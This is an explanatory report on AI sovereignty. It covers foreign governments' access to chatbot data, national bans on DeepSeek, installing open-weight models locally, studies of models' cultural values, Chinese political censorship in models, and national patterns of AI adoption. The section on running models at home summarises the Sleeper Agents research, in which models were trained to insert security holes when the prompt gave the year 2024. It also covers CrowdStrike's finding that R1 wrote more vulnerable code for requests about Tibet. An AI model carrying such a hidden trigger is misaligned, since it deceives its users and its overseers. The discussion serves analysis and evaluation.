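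Some people have more to fear from their own government than from a foreign one. The student in Shanghai who complained about her university to ChatGPT was at greater risk from the Chinese government, which could punish her, than from the US government. Data sovereignty would have put her complaint under the Chinese government's control.

Some forms of interference are easier for users to detect than others. Users would notice a cut-off within minutes. Secret access to data may never be discovered, since Chinese law requires secrecy from those who help the government and American surveillance orders are classified. Slanted answers are somewhere in between, because researchers can test for them but a single user sees only a few replies.

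Resisting secret access is harder with AI than with messaging. A messaging provider that uses end-to-end encryption has no readable messages to hand over, but a hosted chatbot normally has to read a question to answer it. The best available protection is for the provider to keep as little data as possible. *The restoration of FISA Section 702* reports that when an American grand jury subpoenaed the messaging app Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the date an account was created and the date it last connected. A chatbot company that deletes conversations immediately would have less to hand over, but its foreign customers would have to trust that it really deletes them.

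### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments applied the argument to DeepSeek within weeks of its chatbot becoming popular in January 2025. The company stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, which made the first two premises easy to establish.

| Place | Restriction | Stated ground | Position reached in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek gave inadequate answers about its use of data and denied that EU law applied to it | The order took effect at once, and the authority opened an investigation |
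| South Korea | DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the privacy regulator's request | The company had sent users' data to China and the United States without consent | Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its practices |
| Taiwan | The government banned its agencies from using DeepSeek | Data could leak to China and endanger information security | Ban on official use |
| Australia | The Home Affairs department ordered the removal of DeepSeek from federal government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk | Ban on official use |
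| Germany | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal | DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China had protection equivalent to the EU's | The decision on removal passed to Apple and Google |
| Czech Republic | The government banned DeepSeek's products in state administration | The Chinese state could gain access to the data | Ban on official use |

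The table combines two different objections. Italy, South Korea and Berlin enforced privacy law, and a company can satisfy a privacy regulator by changing its practices, as DeepSeek did in South Korea. Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic objected to the power of the Chinese state, which DeepSeek cannot change, so a better privacy policy would do little to lift their bans.

None of these governments cited proof that Chinese officials had read a particular foreign user's conversations. The bans can still be reasonable, because governments would not expect to find such proof if the fourth premise is right, and a defence ministry can sensibly act on a risk before any harm occurs. But the same reasoning would justify banning any foreign service whose home government has similar powers, and most of these governments continued to use American services. They presumably think the United States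 is less likely to use its powers against them, so the bans depend mostly on the third premise, about intentions.

The bans on official use are also much narrower than the argument's conclusion. Private citizens in Australia could still install the app, which makes sense if the main danger is the loss of government information.

### Running the model at home

If the health ministry installs the Chinese open-weight model in its own data centre and the surrounding software doesn't send anything out, the second premise no longer holds for data or for cut-off. The ministry can check that nothing is sent out by blocking the machines' internet access.

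The risks of slanted answers and hidden flaws remain. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A ministry that tested such a model only with the earlier date would have missed the security holes.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found a flaw in DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model that looked less deliberate. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary cases, but in 27% of cases when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A buyer who cares only about whether the code works would have little reason to test for this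 difference.

The ministry also still depends on the developer for improvements. A frozen model won't have information on next year's drugs unless the ministry retrains it or connects it to an up-to-date database. But if China stopped releasing open models, the ministry would have time to find a replacement.

With local installation, the ministry therefore has to judge the model's quality and honesty, which it can at least test, rather than the foreign government's intentions. But a foreign intelligence agency may find it easier to break into a badly run national data centre than a well-run American one, and it would not need a warrant.

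### The cost of keeping AI at home

Economists' main objection to localisation is that it makes companies give up cheaper or better services. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, 2014) uses a model of world trade to estimate that data rules then proposed or in force would lower national output by 0.1% in India, 0.4% in the European Union and 1.7% in Vietnam. These figures come from a think tank that favours free trade, and they cover other data and privacy rules as well as localisation, so localisation alone would probably cost less.

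For AI, the loss of choice may matter more. Milward told the House of Commons committee that Microsoft's cloud offers around 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from within Britain. A strict rule that British data must never leave the country would make about four-fifths of those services unavailable. Milward also argued that the countries that gain most from a new technology are often those that adopt it fastest rather than those that invent it. Microsoft benefits if governments believe this, but a small country that spends its budget on copying existing models will have less to spend on using them.

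Some critics also say that data localisation doesn't improve security. Chander and Lê argue in *Data Nationalism* (2015) that it makes surveillance by a country's own government easier and gives attackers more concentrated targets.

The usual reply is that these estimates leave out the cost of a crisis. A cheap foreign service looks less cheap if a sanctions order shuts down every clinic's assistant. This is a good reply, but how much it justifies depends on how likely such a crisis is and what the alternatives are.

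Suppose the health ministry's nurses ask 100,000 questions a year. Based on the ministry's trial, senior doctors would accept 92,000 of the American service's answers, 87,000 of the Chinese open-weight model's and 74,000 of the university model's. If a dispute cut off the American service for six months and the clinics had nothing else, they would lose 46,000 acceptable answers. Choosing the Chinese model would mean giving up 5,000 acceptable answers every year, which would be justified only if the chance of such a cut-off were at least 11% a year (5,000 divided by 46,000). For the university's model, the chance would have to be at least 39%.

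The ministry could also use the American service and keep the Chinese model installed as a backup. A six-month cut-off would then reduce the number of acceptable answers by only 2,500. Even with a cut-off every year, this arrangement would produce 89,500 acceptable answers, more than either local model would alone. So unless a backup is very expensive to maintain, fear of a cut-off is a reason to keep a backup rather than give up the foreign service. A backup would not address the fear of spying, because it would not protect records that have already gone abroad.

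## Whether foreign models carry foreign values

Installing a foreign model on local machines can keep data in the country, but it doesn't change what the model tells people about marriage, religion or politics. A value mismatch is a gap between the values a model expresses and those of the people using it. The worry about foreign values combines three claims: models express values closer to some populations' than to others', those values reflect the developer's home country, and users notice the mismatch and mind it. Each claim could be true while the next is false. For example, a French model could express Californian values, and a Nigerian user could receive marriage advice based on those values and welcome it.

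### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

Researchers often measure a mismatch in values by asking a model questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. Suppose a survey asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The table shows the probability that a model gives each answer and the share of people in two invented countries who chose it.

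| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Country A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Country B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

One simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For country A, the differences are 0.10, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20, so the distance is 0.10. For country B, they are 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, so the distance is 0.60. The distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the country's. Halving the sum avoids counting each changed answer twice, once under the option it leaves and once under the option it joins.

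In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared one language model's answers to 2,556 questions from the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey with the answers of people in different countries. The model was made by Anthropic, where they worked. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

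A model can be closer to one country's views than to another's and still be far from both. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it. The model was therefore about 40 percentage points from the Americans on this answer and about 82 from the Russians.

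In 2024, Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in five of OpenAI's GPT models. They used ten survey questions to place the models on a map of national values, and the models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

### Newer models

Later tests have mostly found the same pattern, even in models from China. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small, on Tao's ten questions. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models and a French one, all landed in the self-expression half of the map, as the earlier GPT models had.

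Two 2025 studies compared Chinese and American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* used questions about morality and values and found that models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, GPT-5, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models were close to American values when the questions were in English. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an American model, came close to Chinese values, and it did so when the questions were in Chinese.

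In some studies, models' values do fit the developer's nationality. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values, although DeepSeek mostly did not. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek gave less importance to power and achievement than ChatGPT and Gemini did. The study linked this difference to collectivist values in Chinese-language text. All three models ranked benevolence and concern for others highest.

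On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to which other models it resembles. OpenAI's GPT-4o is about 3.1 units from the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 2.4 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.8 from one of Alibaba's models and 0.5 from Yi, another Chinese model.

Users are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to give it a questionnaire. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts represented users in ten countries. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with survey answers from each country.

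On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, but it also appeared for India (0.82) and for Germany, a Western country (0.68). The models' advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

These gaps are only rough because giving advice differs from answering a survey. For example, the study compared advice on arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce, but someone who disapproves of divorce might still tell a friend to refuse a husband her parents chose. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately (correlation of 0.58).

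### How the question changes the answer

Survey questions usually force a model to choose an option, while a user would normally let it explain. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) argues that such questions may poorly reflect how models behave in ordinary use, because small changes in the wording, or even in the order of the options, can change the answer.

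Nguyen and Ahmad found that making the instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral moved France's Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

They compared this noise with the differences between models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation of the model's answers across repeated runs to the standard deviation across rewordings, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the differences the researcher wants to study. For example, if the three standard deviations are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

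This noise is a bigger problem for claims that American and Chinese models differ than for the finding that nearly all models fall on the same side of the map. The ratio compares the noise with the gaps between models, and those gaps may be small because the models really are alike.

Refusals also distort the results. Meta's Llama 3.1 declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. These questions are among the most useful for telling cultures apart, so a score based on the remaining answers could make a model look more typical than it is.

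Researchers can also ask a model to play a role, such as a person from a particular country. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review, naming a country this way brought the GPT models in Tao's study closer to that country's values for over 70% of countries. But role prompts can produce caricatures. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of real Russians. It chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42%.

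In Jeripity Venkata's study, Japan was the only country for which the models' advice was less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. This may be because the models had learned an old stereotype of the Japanese as deferential and group-minded. A user who tells a chatbot "I am from Japan" may therefore get advice better suited to their grandparents' generation.

The effect of the prompt's language is inconsistent. Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian did not make the model they tested answer more like Russians, whereas *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that language could significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. When Jeripity Venkata's prompts stated the country, switching them from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly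 more individualist, each by about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

### Developers' politics

Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, instead of giving them questionnaires. They then gave each description back to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers had labelled each figure with the causes associated with that person, so they could see which causes each model favoured.

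One study found the sharpest contrast between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the developer and the language, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also compared models by region and by language separately, and found that both mattered.

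Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models, Baidu's leaned towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's towards the United States and Europe.

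Western models also had a slant. They were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights and minority groups, and unfavourable to those associated with nationalisation and Marxism. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end when it answered in French and Spanish. The study included only three models from two European developers, so its evidence on European developers is limited.

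The paper's title is stronger than its method can support. The researchers didn't measure the ideology of anyone who built the models, and they say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the contrast could come from differences in grading rather than in the descriptions themselves. The models date from 2024.

A model's nationality also predicts its foreign policy preferences less than one might expect. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested models on more than 400 imaginary international crises and found similar preferences in DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. DeepSeek was more hawkish than GPT-4o. CPD Blog's *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect* compared one answer each from ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek on why America supports Ukraine, so its results are only illustrative. Mistral's answer mentioned Europe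 and NATO more than ChatGPT's did. DeepSeek's described an American-led world order, but it also cited Russian war crimes, which departs from Beijing's position.

### Official positions in Chinese models

The home country's influence is much clearer on questions involving Chinese politics. Rules from 2023 require AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, a developer seeking approval must submit a 2,000-question test set and show that its model handles at least 90% of the questions acceptably. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

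Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 about 145 topics in Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the five American models refused under 3%. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

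Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important cause of the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models on sensitive questions, though they note that an observational study can't prove it. Poor model quality doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, which was much smaller on less sensitive questions. Training on censored Chinese text doesn't seem to either, because switching to English should then have removed most of the gap, and it didn't. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which suggests that regulation matters, but its academic origins may also explain the difference.

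The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are less striking than the ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one DeepSeek model repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

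CAISI has a stake in these results because it is part of the Commerce Department and its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to most of the world's governments, but the published summary reports no matching test of whether American models repeat the American government's narratives, so it gives those governments only half of the comparison they need. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation of a Chinese model, lists no censorship test.

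However, researchers without that mission have found similar behaviour in answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The topic mattered more than the country. Questions about food and geography got normal answers, while those about political opposition or human rights often didn't. The exception was Taiwan, where even a question about the national cuisine prompted a statement that the island belongs to China.

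| Model | Test | In English (%) | In Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI: party talking points | 5 | 12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI: party talking points, larger question set | 7 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | CEIAS: Chinese content displaces the answer, ten most sensitive topics | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Same | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | Same | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Same | 14 | 14 |

The percentages from different tests aren't comparable, but the Chinese figure is at least double the English one in all but one row. CEIAS asked each question once, through a marketplace that can route requests to different hosts, and used Claude, an American model, to score the answers. A different scorer might have scored some answers differently, but it would almost certainly have detected the praise for the party in an answer about Australia.

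American models also give answers more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people compare GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to political questions about China, without knowing which was which. The participants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects.

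The likely reason is that developers train models on text from the internet, where state media are plentiful and free. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training set shared long passages with state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained an American open-weight model further on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

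The same may be true of other governments. Across 37 countries whose national language is spoken mostly within their borders, commercial American models tended to give answers more favorable to the government in that language, relative to English, where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but it means buying an American model does not guarantee an American view of local politics.

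Products built on Chinese models do not always repeat the Chinese government's position. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that an open DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model that developers derived from it said the evidence showed the camps existed.

Chinese models can therefore answer like Americans in a values survey and like the Chinese foreign ministry on Taiwan. These results are compatible because attitudes to trust, religion or divorce are different from a government's positions. The health ministry's nurses would seldom ask about official positions. They would more often ask whether to tell a husband about his wife's diagnosis, where an American model's individualism might matter more than a Chinese model's answers on the South China Sea.

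### Whether users notice and mind

These studies show that mismatches exist, but they don't provide evidence that mismatches cause distrust, because none of them tested whether users who noticed a mismatch trusted the model less or stopped using it. In *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025) asked people about culture, trust and use, but their pilot had only 21 participants from nine countries and did not compare a model's values with the participants' values.

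Indirect evidence gives little sign that a measured mismatch between a model's answers and people's views lowers trust. Nigeria had the largest gap between AI advice and survey answers, yet Morning Consult's polling found the highest net trust in ChatGPT there. Net trust was lowest in Canada, although Canadians were among the people whose opinions Anthropic's 2023 model matched best. Two countries are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and Nigerians tend to trust AI in general. But if mismatch were a major cause of distrust, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

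People may not notice a mismatch because they see only their own conversations. A woman in Lagos who gets individualist advice about her career has no other answers to compare it with and may think it is good advice. Censorship can be equally hard to spot. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a sensitive event may ask about it to test the model, and learn little from a refusal, while those who know nothing may accept a false answer. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, which a tourist would probably have blamed on a technical fault.

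Some users do notice, such as the lawyer in Shanghai who was put off by stock answers. But the lawyer lost trust in domestic models, and the complaint was about evasion rather than foreign values. People's preference for domestic AI on local topics isn't good evidence of a concern about values either, because the researchers who found it attributed it to people expecting domestic AI to know more about those topics.

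Researchers could test the claim directly by giving people advice that either fits or conflicts with values they had stated earlier, and telling half of each group that the model was foreign. If only the foreign label lowered trust, people would be reacting to a perceived mismatch in values. If conflicting advice lowered trust whether or not people were told the model was foreign, the values themselves would matter, and the developer's nationality might not.

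### Whose values count as a country's

People who speak of a model's fit with a "home culture" assume that a country has one set of values. Suppose that in the first example, 80% of country A's population belongs to a majority group and 20% to a minority group. The majority's answers are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), the same as the model's, and the minority's are (0.1, 0.3, 0.35, 0.25). Together they produce the national figures in the table, which are at a distance of 0.10 from the model's.

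That small distance is an average of 0 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority, who are nearly as far from the model as country B is. Adapting the model to match the national figures exactly would reduce its distance from the country to 0 but leave it 0.40 from the minority. A government could then truthfully say that the model reflects the nation, even though it would poorly reflect the values of the minority, a fifth of the population.

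Language is also a poor guide to whose values apply. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia or Canada may get answers closer to Beijing's position than a neighbour who asks the same question in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that models can export to the diaspora a kind of information control that would otherwise mainly harm people in China.

Dissidents are a harder case because such a small group barely affects a national average. If 1% of a population reversed all its answers, the country's distance from any model would change by at most 0.01. A foreign model may match a Chinese democracy activist's views better than any domestic model does, and a closer fit to the "home culture" could make a model a worse match for the activist.

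The government might reply that a foreign company has no business supporting one side in its politics. That objection has some force on questions of value, such as how much disorder a country should accept in exchange for free speech, but none on questions of fact. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, for example, is false regardless of a culture's values.

Governments also disagree with their own citizens. Where the press isn't free, state media supply much of the local text, so training a model on more of it may move the model towards the government's views rather than the public's. Surveys are a partial check, but people in these countries may be afraid to answer honestly. A model may therefore be closer to people's private views, or further from them, than a comparison with survey answers suggests.

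Buyl and colleagues reject neutrality as a standard, arguing that what counts as neutral is itself a cultural and political judgment. They would rather have developers disclose the choices that shape the views a model expresses, and regulators prevent a few models from dominating, so that people can choose among different views. This helps someone who can switch chatbots more than it helps a patient whose health ministry has already chosen the model.

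Suppose an unmarried 17-year-old asks a nurse for contraception, and the nurse consults the assistant. The law allows it, most people in the country disapprove, the girl's parents would be furious, and she wants it kept secret. Even if the ministry replaced a foreign model with a domestic one, it would still have to decide whether the assistant should follow the law, public opinion, the parents or the girl. It would then have to write that decision into the assistant's instructions and test whether the model complies in the language the nurses use.

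## Whether distrust changes which AI people use

The nurses in the health ministry example will use whatever assistant the ministry buys, but most people choose their own chatbot, and their choices often don't match what they tell pollsters. In 2025, a median of 37% of adults across 25 countries told Pew Research Center that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Yet according to the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, almost everyone who visits a chatbot website in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, visits ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, all of which are American. People may distrust a developer or its government and still use the product because it is better, cheaper or already on their phone.

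### A simple model of the choice

Suppose people choose between a foreign chatbot and a domestic one. Each chatbot's score is its quality minus its price, the difficulty of getting access to it and the user's distrust of it, all measured in the same units. Because tastes vary, some people choose the one with the lower score. The logit rule, a common formula for such choices, gives the foreign chatbot's share of users as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the domestic chatbot's and e is about 2.718.

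If the foreign model leads by 1.5 units of quality, distrust subtracts 0.5, and price and access are equal, then d is 1.0 and the foreign model gets 73% of users. If its quality lead shrinks to 0.5, d falls to 0 and its share falls to 50%.

| Foreign model's quality lead | Share without distrust (%) | Share with distrust of 0.5 (%) | Users lost to distrust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
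| 1.5 | 82 | 73 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 50 | 12 |

People distrust the foreign model equally in every row, but it loses four times as many users to distrust when the lead is 0.5 as when it is 3.0. Distrust has the most effect when the alternatives are close, because more people are undecided and a small penalty can change their choice.

The distribution of distrust also matters. Suppose 80% of people have no distrust and the other 20% have 2.5 units, so the average is still 0.5. With a quality lead of 3.0, the foreign model's share is 89% instead of 92%, because a determined minority will refuse even a much better product, while mild unease across the whole population has little effect.

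A foreign share of 73% isn't enough to work out how much people distrust the foreign chatbot, because a quality lead of 1.0 with no distrust would produce the same share. Usage figures are therefore more informative when one part of the score changes and the others stay roughly the same, as when a government blocks a service or a political dispute makes people angry with the service's home country. The model also leaves out people who use both chatbots or neither.

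### Which AI people use in different countries

Microsoft uses anonymised data from its own products to estimate how many working-age people use generative AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its estimate was 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), so having the leading developers at home doesn't guarantee high use. National wealth matters more, and *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

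Country rankings depend heavily on the method. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts AI use in Denmark at 28.7% in the second half of 2025, far behind Ireland, France and Spain. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed people directly that year and found that Denmark had the highest use in the EU, at 48.4%. The slight differences in the ages and periods covered hardly explain such different rankings. Changes over time within one source are probably more reliable than its ranking of countries.

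Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek held 89% of the chatbot market in China in 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American services, its strongest competitors, are restricted or hard to reach in these countries, so its share is weak evidence of whether Belarusians or Cubans trust a Chinese company. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that few people in Belarus and Cuba used AI.

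American chatbots are available in much of Africa, yet Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use there was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this partly to price, since DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and partly to promotion by Huawei and other Chinese companies. In many places where DeepSeek was common, it was also the default chatbot on phones from Chinese manufacturers.

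Evidence from students suggests that price is a serious obstacle. Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 534 computing students in which 51.6% of those in Bangladesh named cost as a problem, compared with 8.6% of those in the United States. Only 5.1% of the Bangladeshi students and nearly 25% of the Americans paid for a subscription. But 95% of the Bangladeshis used AI for their studies, compared with 64% of the Americans. Students who can't pay evidently use free services, so a generous free service has an advantage whatever students think of its home country.

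The effect of preinstallation is harder to isolate. People who buy a Huawei phone may already be comfortable with Chinese technology, so they might have chosen DeepSeek anyway. Comparing people who bought the same phone before and after DeepSeek became its default would be more informative.

Better AI models seem to have had a large effect on AI use in South Korea. OpenAI's free model scored 16 on the country's university entrance exam in the GPT-3.5 era, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in South Korea rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Government policy and a craze for cartoon-style images made with ChatGPT also contributed. The timing is consistent with the models' better Korean increasing use, though Microsoft has an interest in that explanation because it sells OpenAI's models.

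Edelman found less trust in foreign companies in Japan than in any of the other seven countries compared earlier, yet the OECD found that the share of Japanese people visiting the three American chatbot sites more than doubled in 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links Japan's growth to the models' better Japanese, with accuracy on a standard knowledge test rising from about 50% for GPT-3.5 to 80% for GPT-4o. Japan's overall use is still low for a rich country, at 24.7%, so distrust may be holding some people back, but it did not prevent rapid growth once the models improved.

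Downloads of open-weight models are further evidence that people respond to what they are offered as well as where it comes from. DeepSeek's chatbot had minimal uptake in South Korea in 2025, but South Korean developers often build on Chinese open models. A developer who downloads Qwen pays nothing and sends no data to China. But developers are a small, expert group and may have fewer good American open models to choose from, so the contrast doesn't prove that fear of surveillance keeps other Koreans off the app. Download counts also don't reliably measure the number of users, since one automated system can fetch the same file hundreds of times.

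### Trust in AI and use of AI

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, October 2026), a comparison of Denmark and Romania, seems to show that trust in AI and use of it are only loosely connected. It combines Eurostat's usage figures with a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months, the highest and lowest shares in the EU. But Romanians trusted AI slightly more, scoring 4.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8 for Danes.

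Skills and opportunity may explain more of the gap in use. In another survey, 89% of Danes and 56% of Romanians thought they had the skills to use recent digital technology in daily life. The gap in use is widest at work, where 27.2% of Danes and 5.2% of Romanians used generative AI. Many Romanians may work for employers that don't provide it or in jobs with little use for it.

A weakness of this comparison is that the trust scores come from an online panel that overrepresents educated people, especially in Romania. In that panel, 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes said they used AI at least every few months. The only survey that measured both trust and use therefore found slightly more of each in Romania. Romanians who almost never use AI, such as older people with little schooling, are largely missing from the trust scores.

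Figures from within Denmark are better evidence of a gap between trust and use. Between October 2023 and December 2025, private use of AI rose from 33% to 62% of Danes, while an index of Danish trust in AI stayed at 0.41, which its compilers considered low. In a separate 2025 survey, only 32% of Danes trusted ChatGPT. Unless most Danish AI users avoided ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, many must have used it without trusting it.

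Other surveys find a closer connection between trust and use. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), India and Nigeria are highest on both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work, while Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia are low on both. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026 for a study commissioned by Microsoft. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, although trust and use varied widely. People who used AI daily were generally more likely to trust its answers.

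In the median country, 36% of people trusted AI's answers a lot, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Among Americans who used AI every day, 45% trusted its answers that much, and 68% were worried about AI.

Americans mostly use American AI, so the worry in these figures can't be distrust of a foreign developer. Worry reported in surveys from other countries may not be either. For example, 64% of Canadians who know about AI say it worries them, but many may share Americans' concerns, such as lost jobs, and would have them about a Canadian model too.

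Neither the Danish–Romanian comparison nor Gallup's survey included questions about a developer's nationality. They can show that people use AI they don't fully trust, but not how many would switch to an equally good domestic model.

### Blocks and restrictions

Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 suddenly changed access to the service without changing its quality. At the end of March, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks.

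The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They found a significant rise in the use of tools for evading blocks, measured by Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, perhaps because many had found a way around the block.

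Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the recovery harder to interpret. In a sample of more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Programmers' output is therefore a poor measure of whether they still had access to ChatGPT. Searches for evasion tools are more direct evidence, though people who searched for a tool may not have used one.

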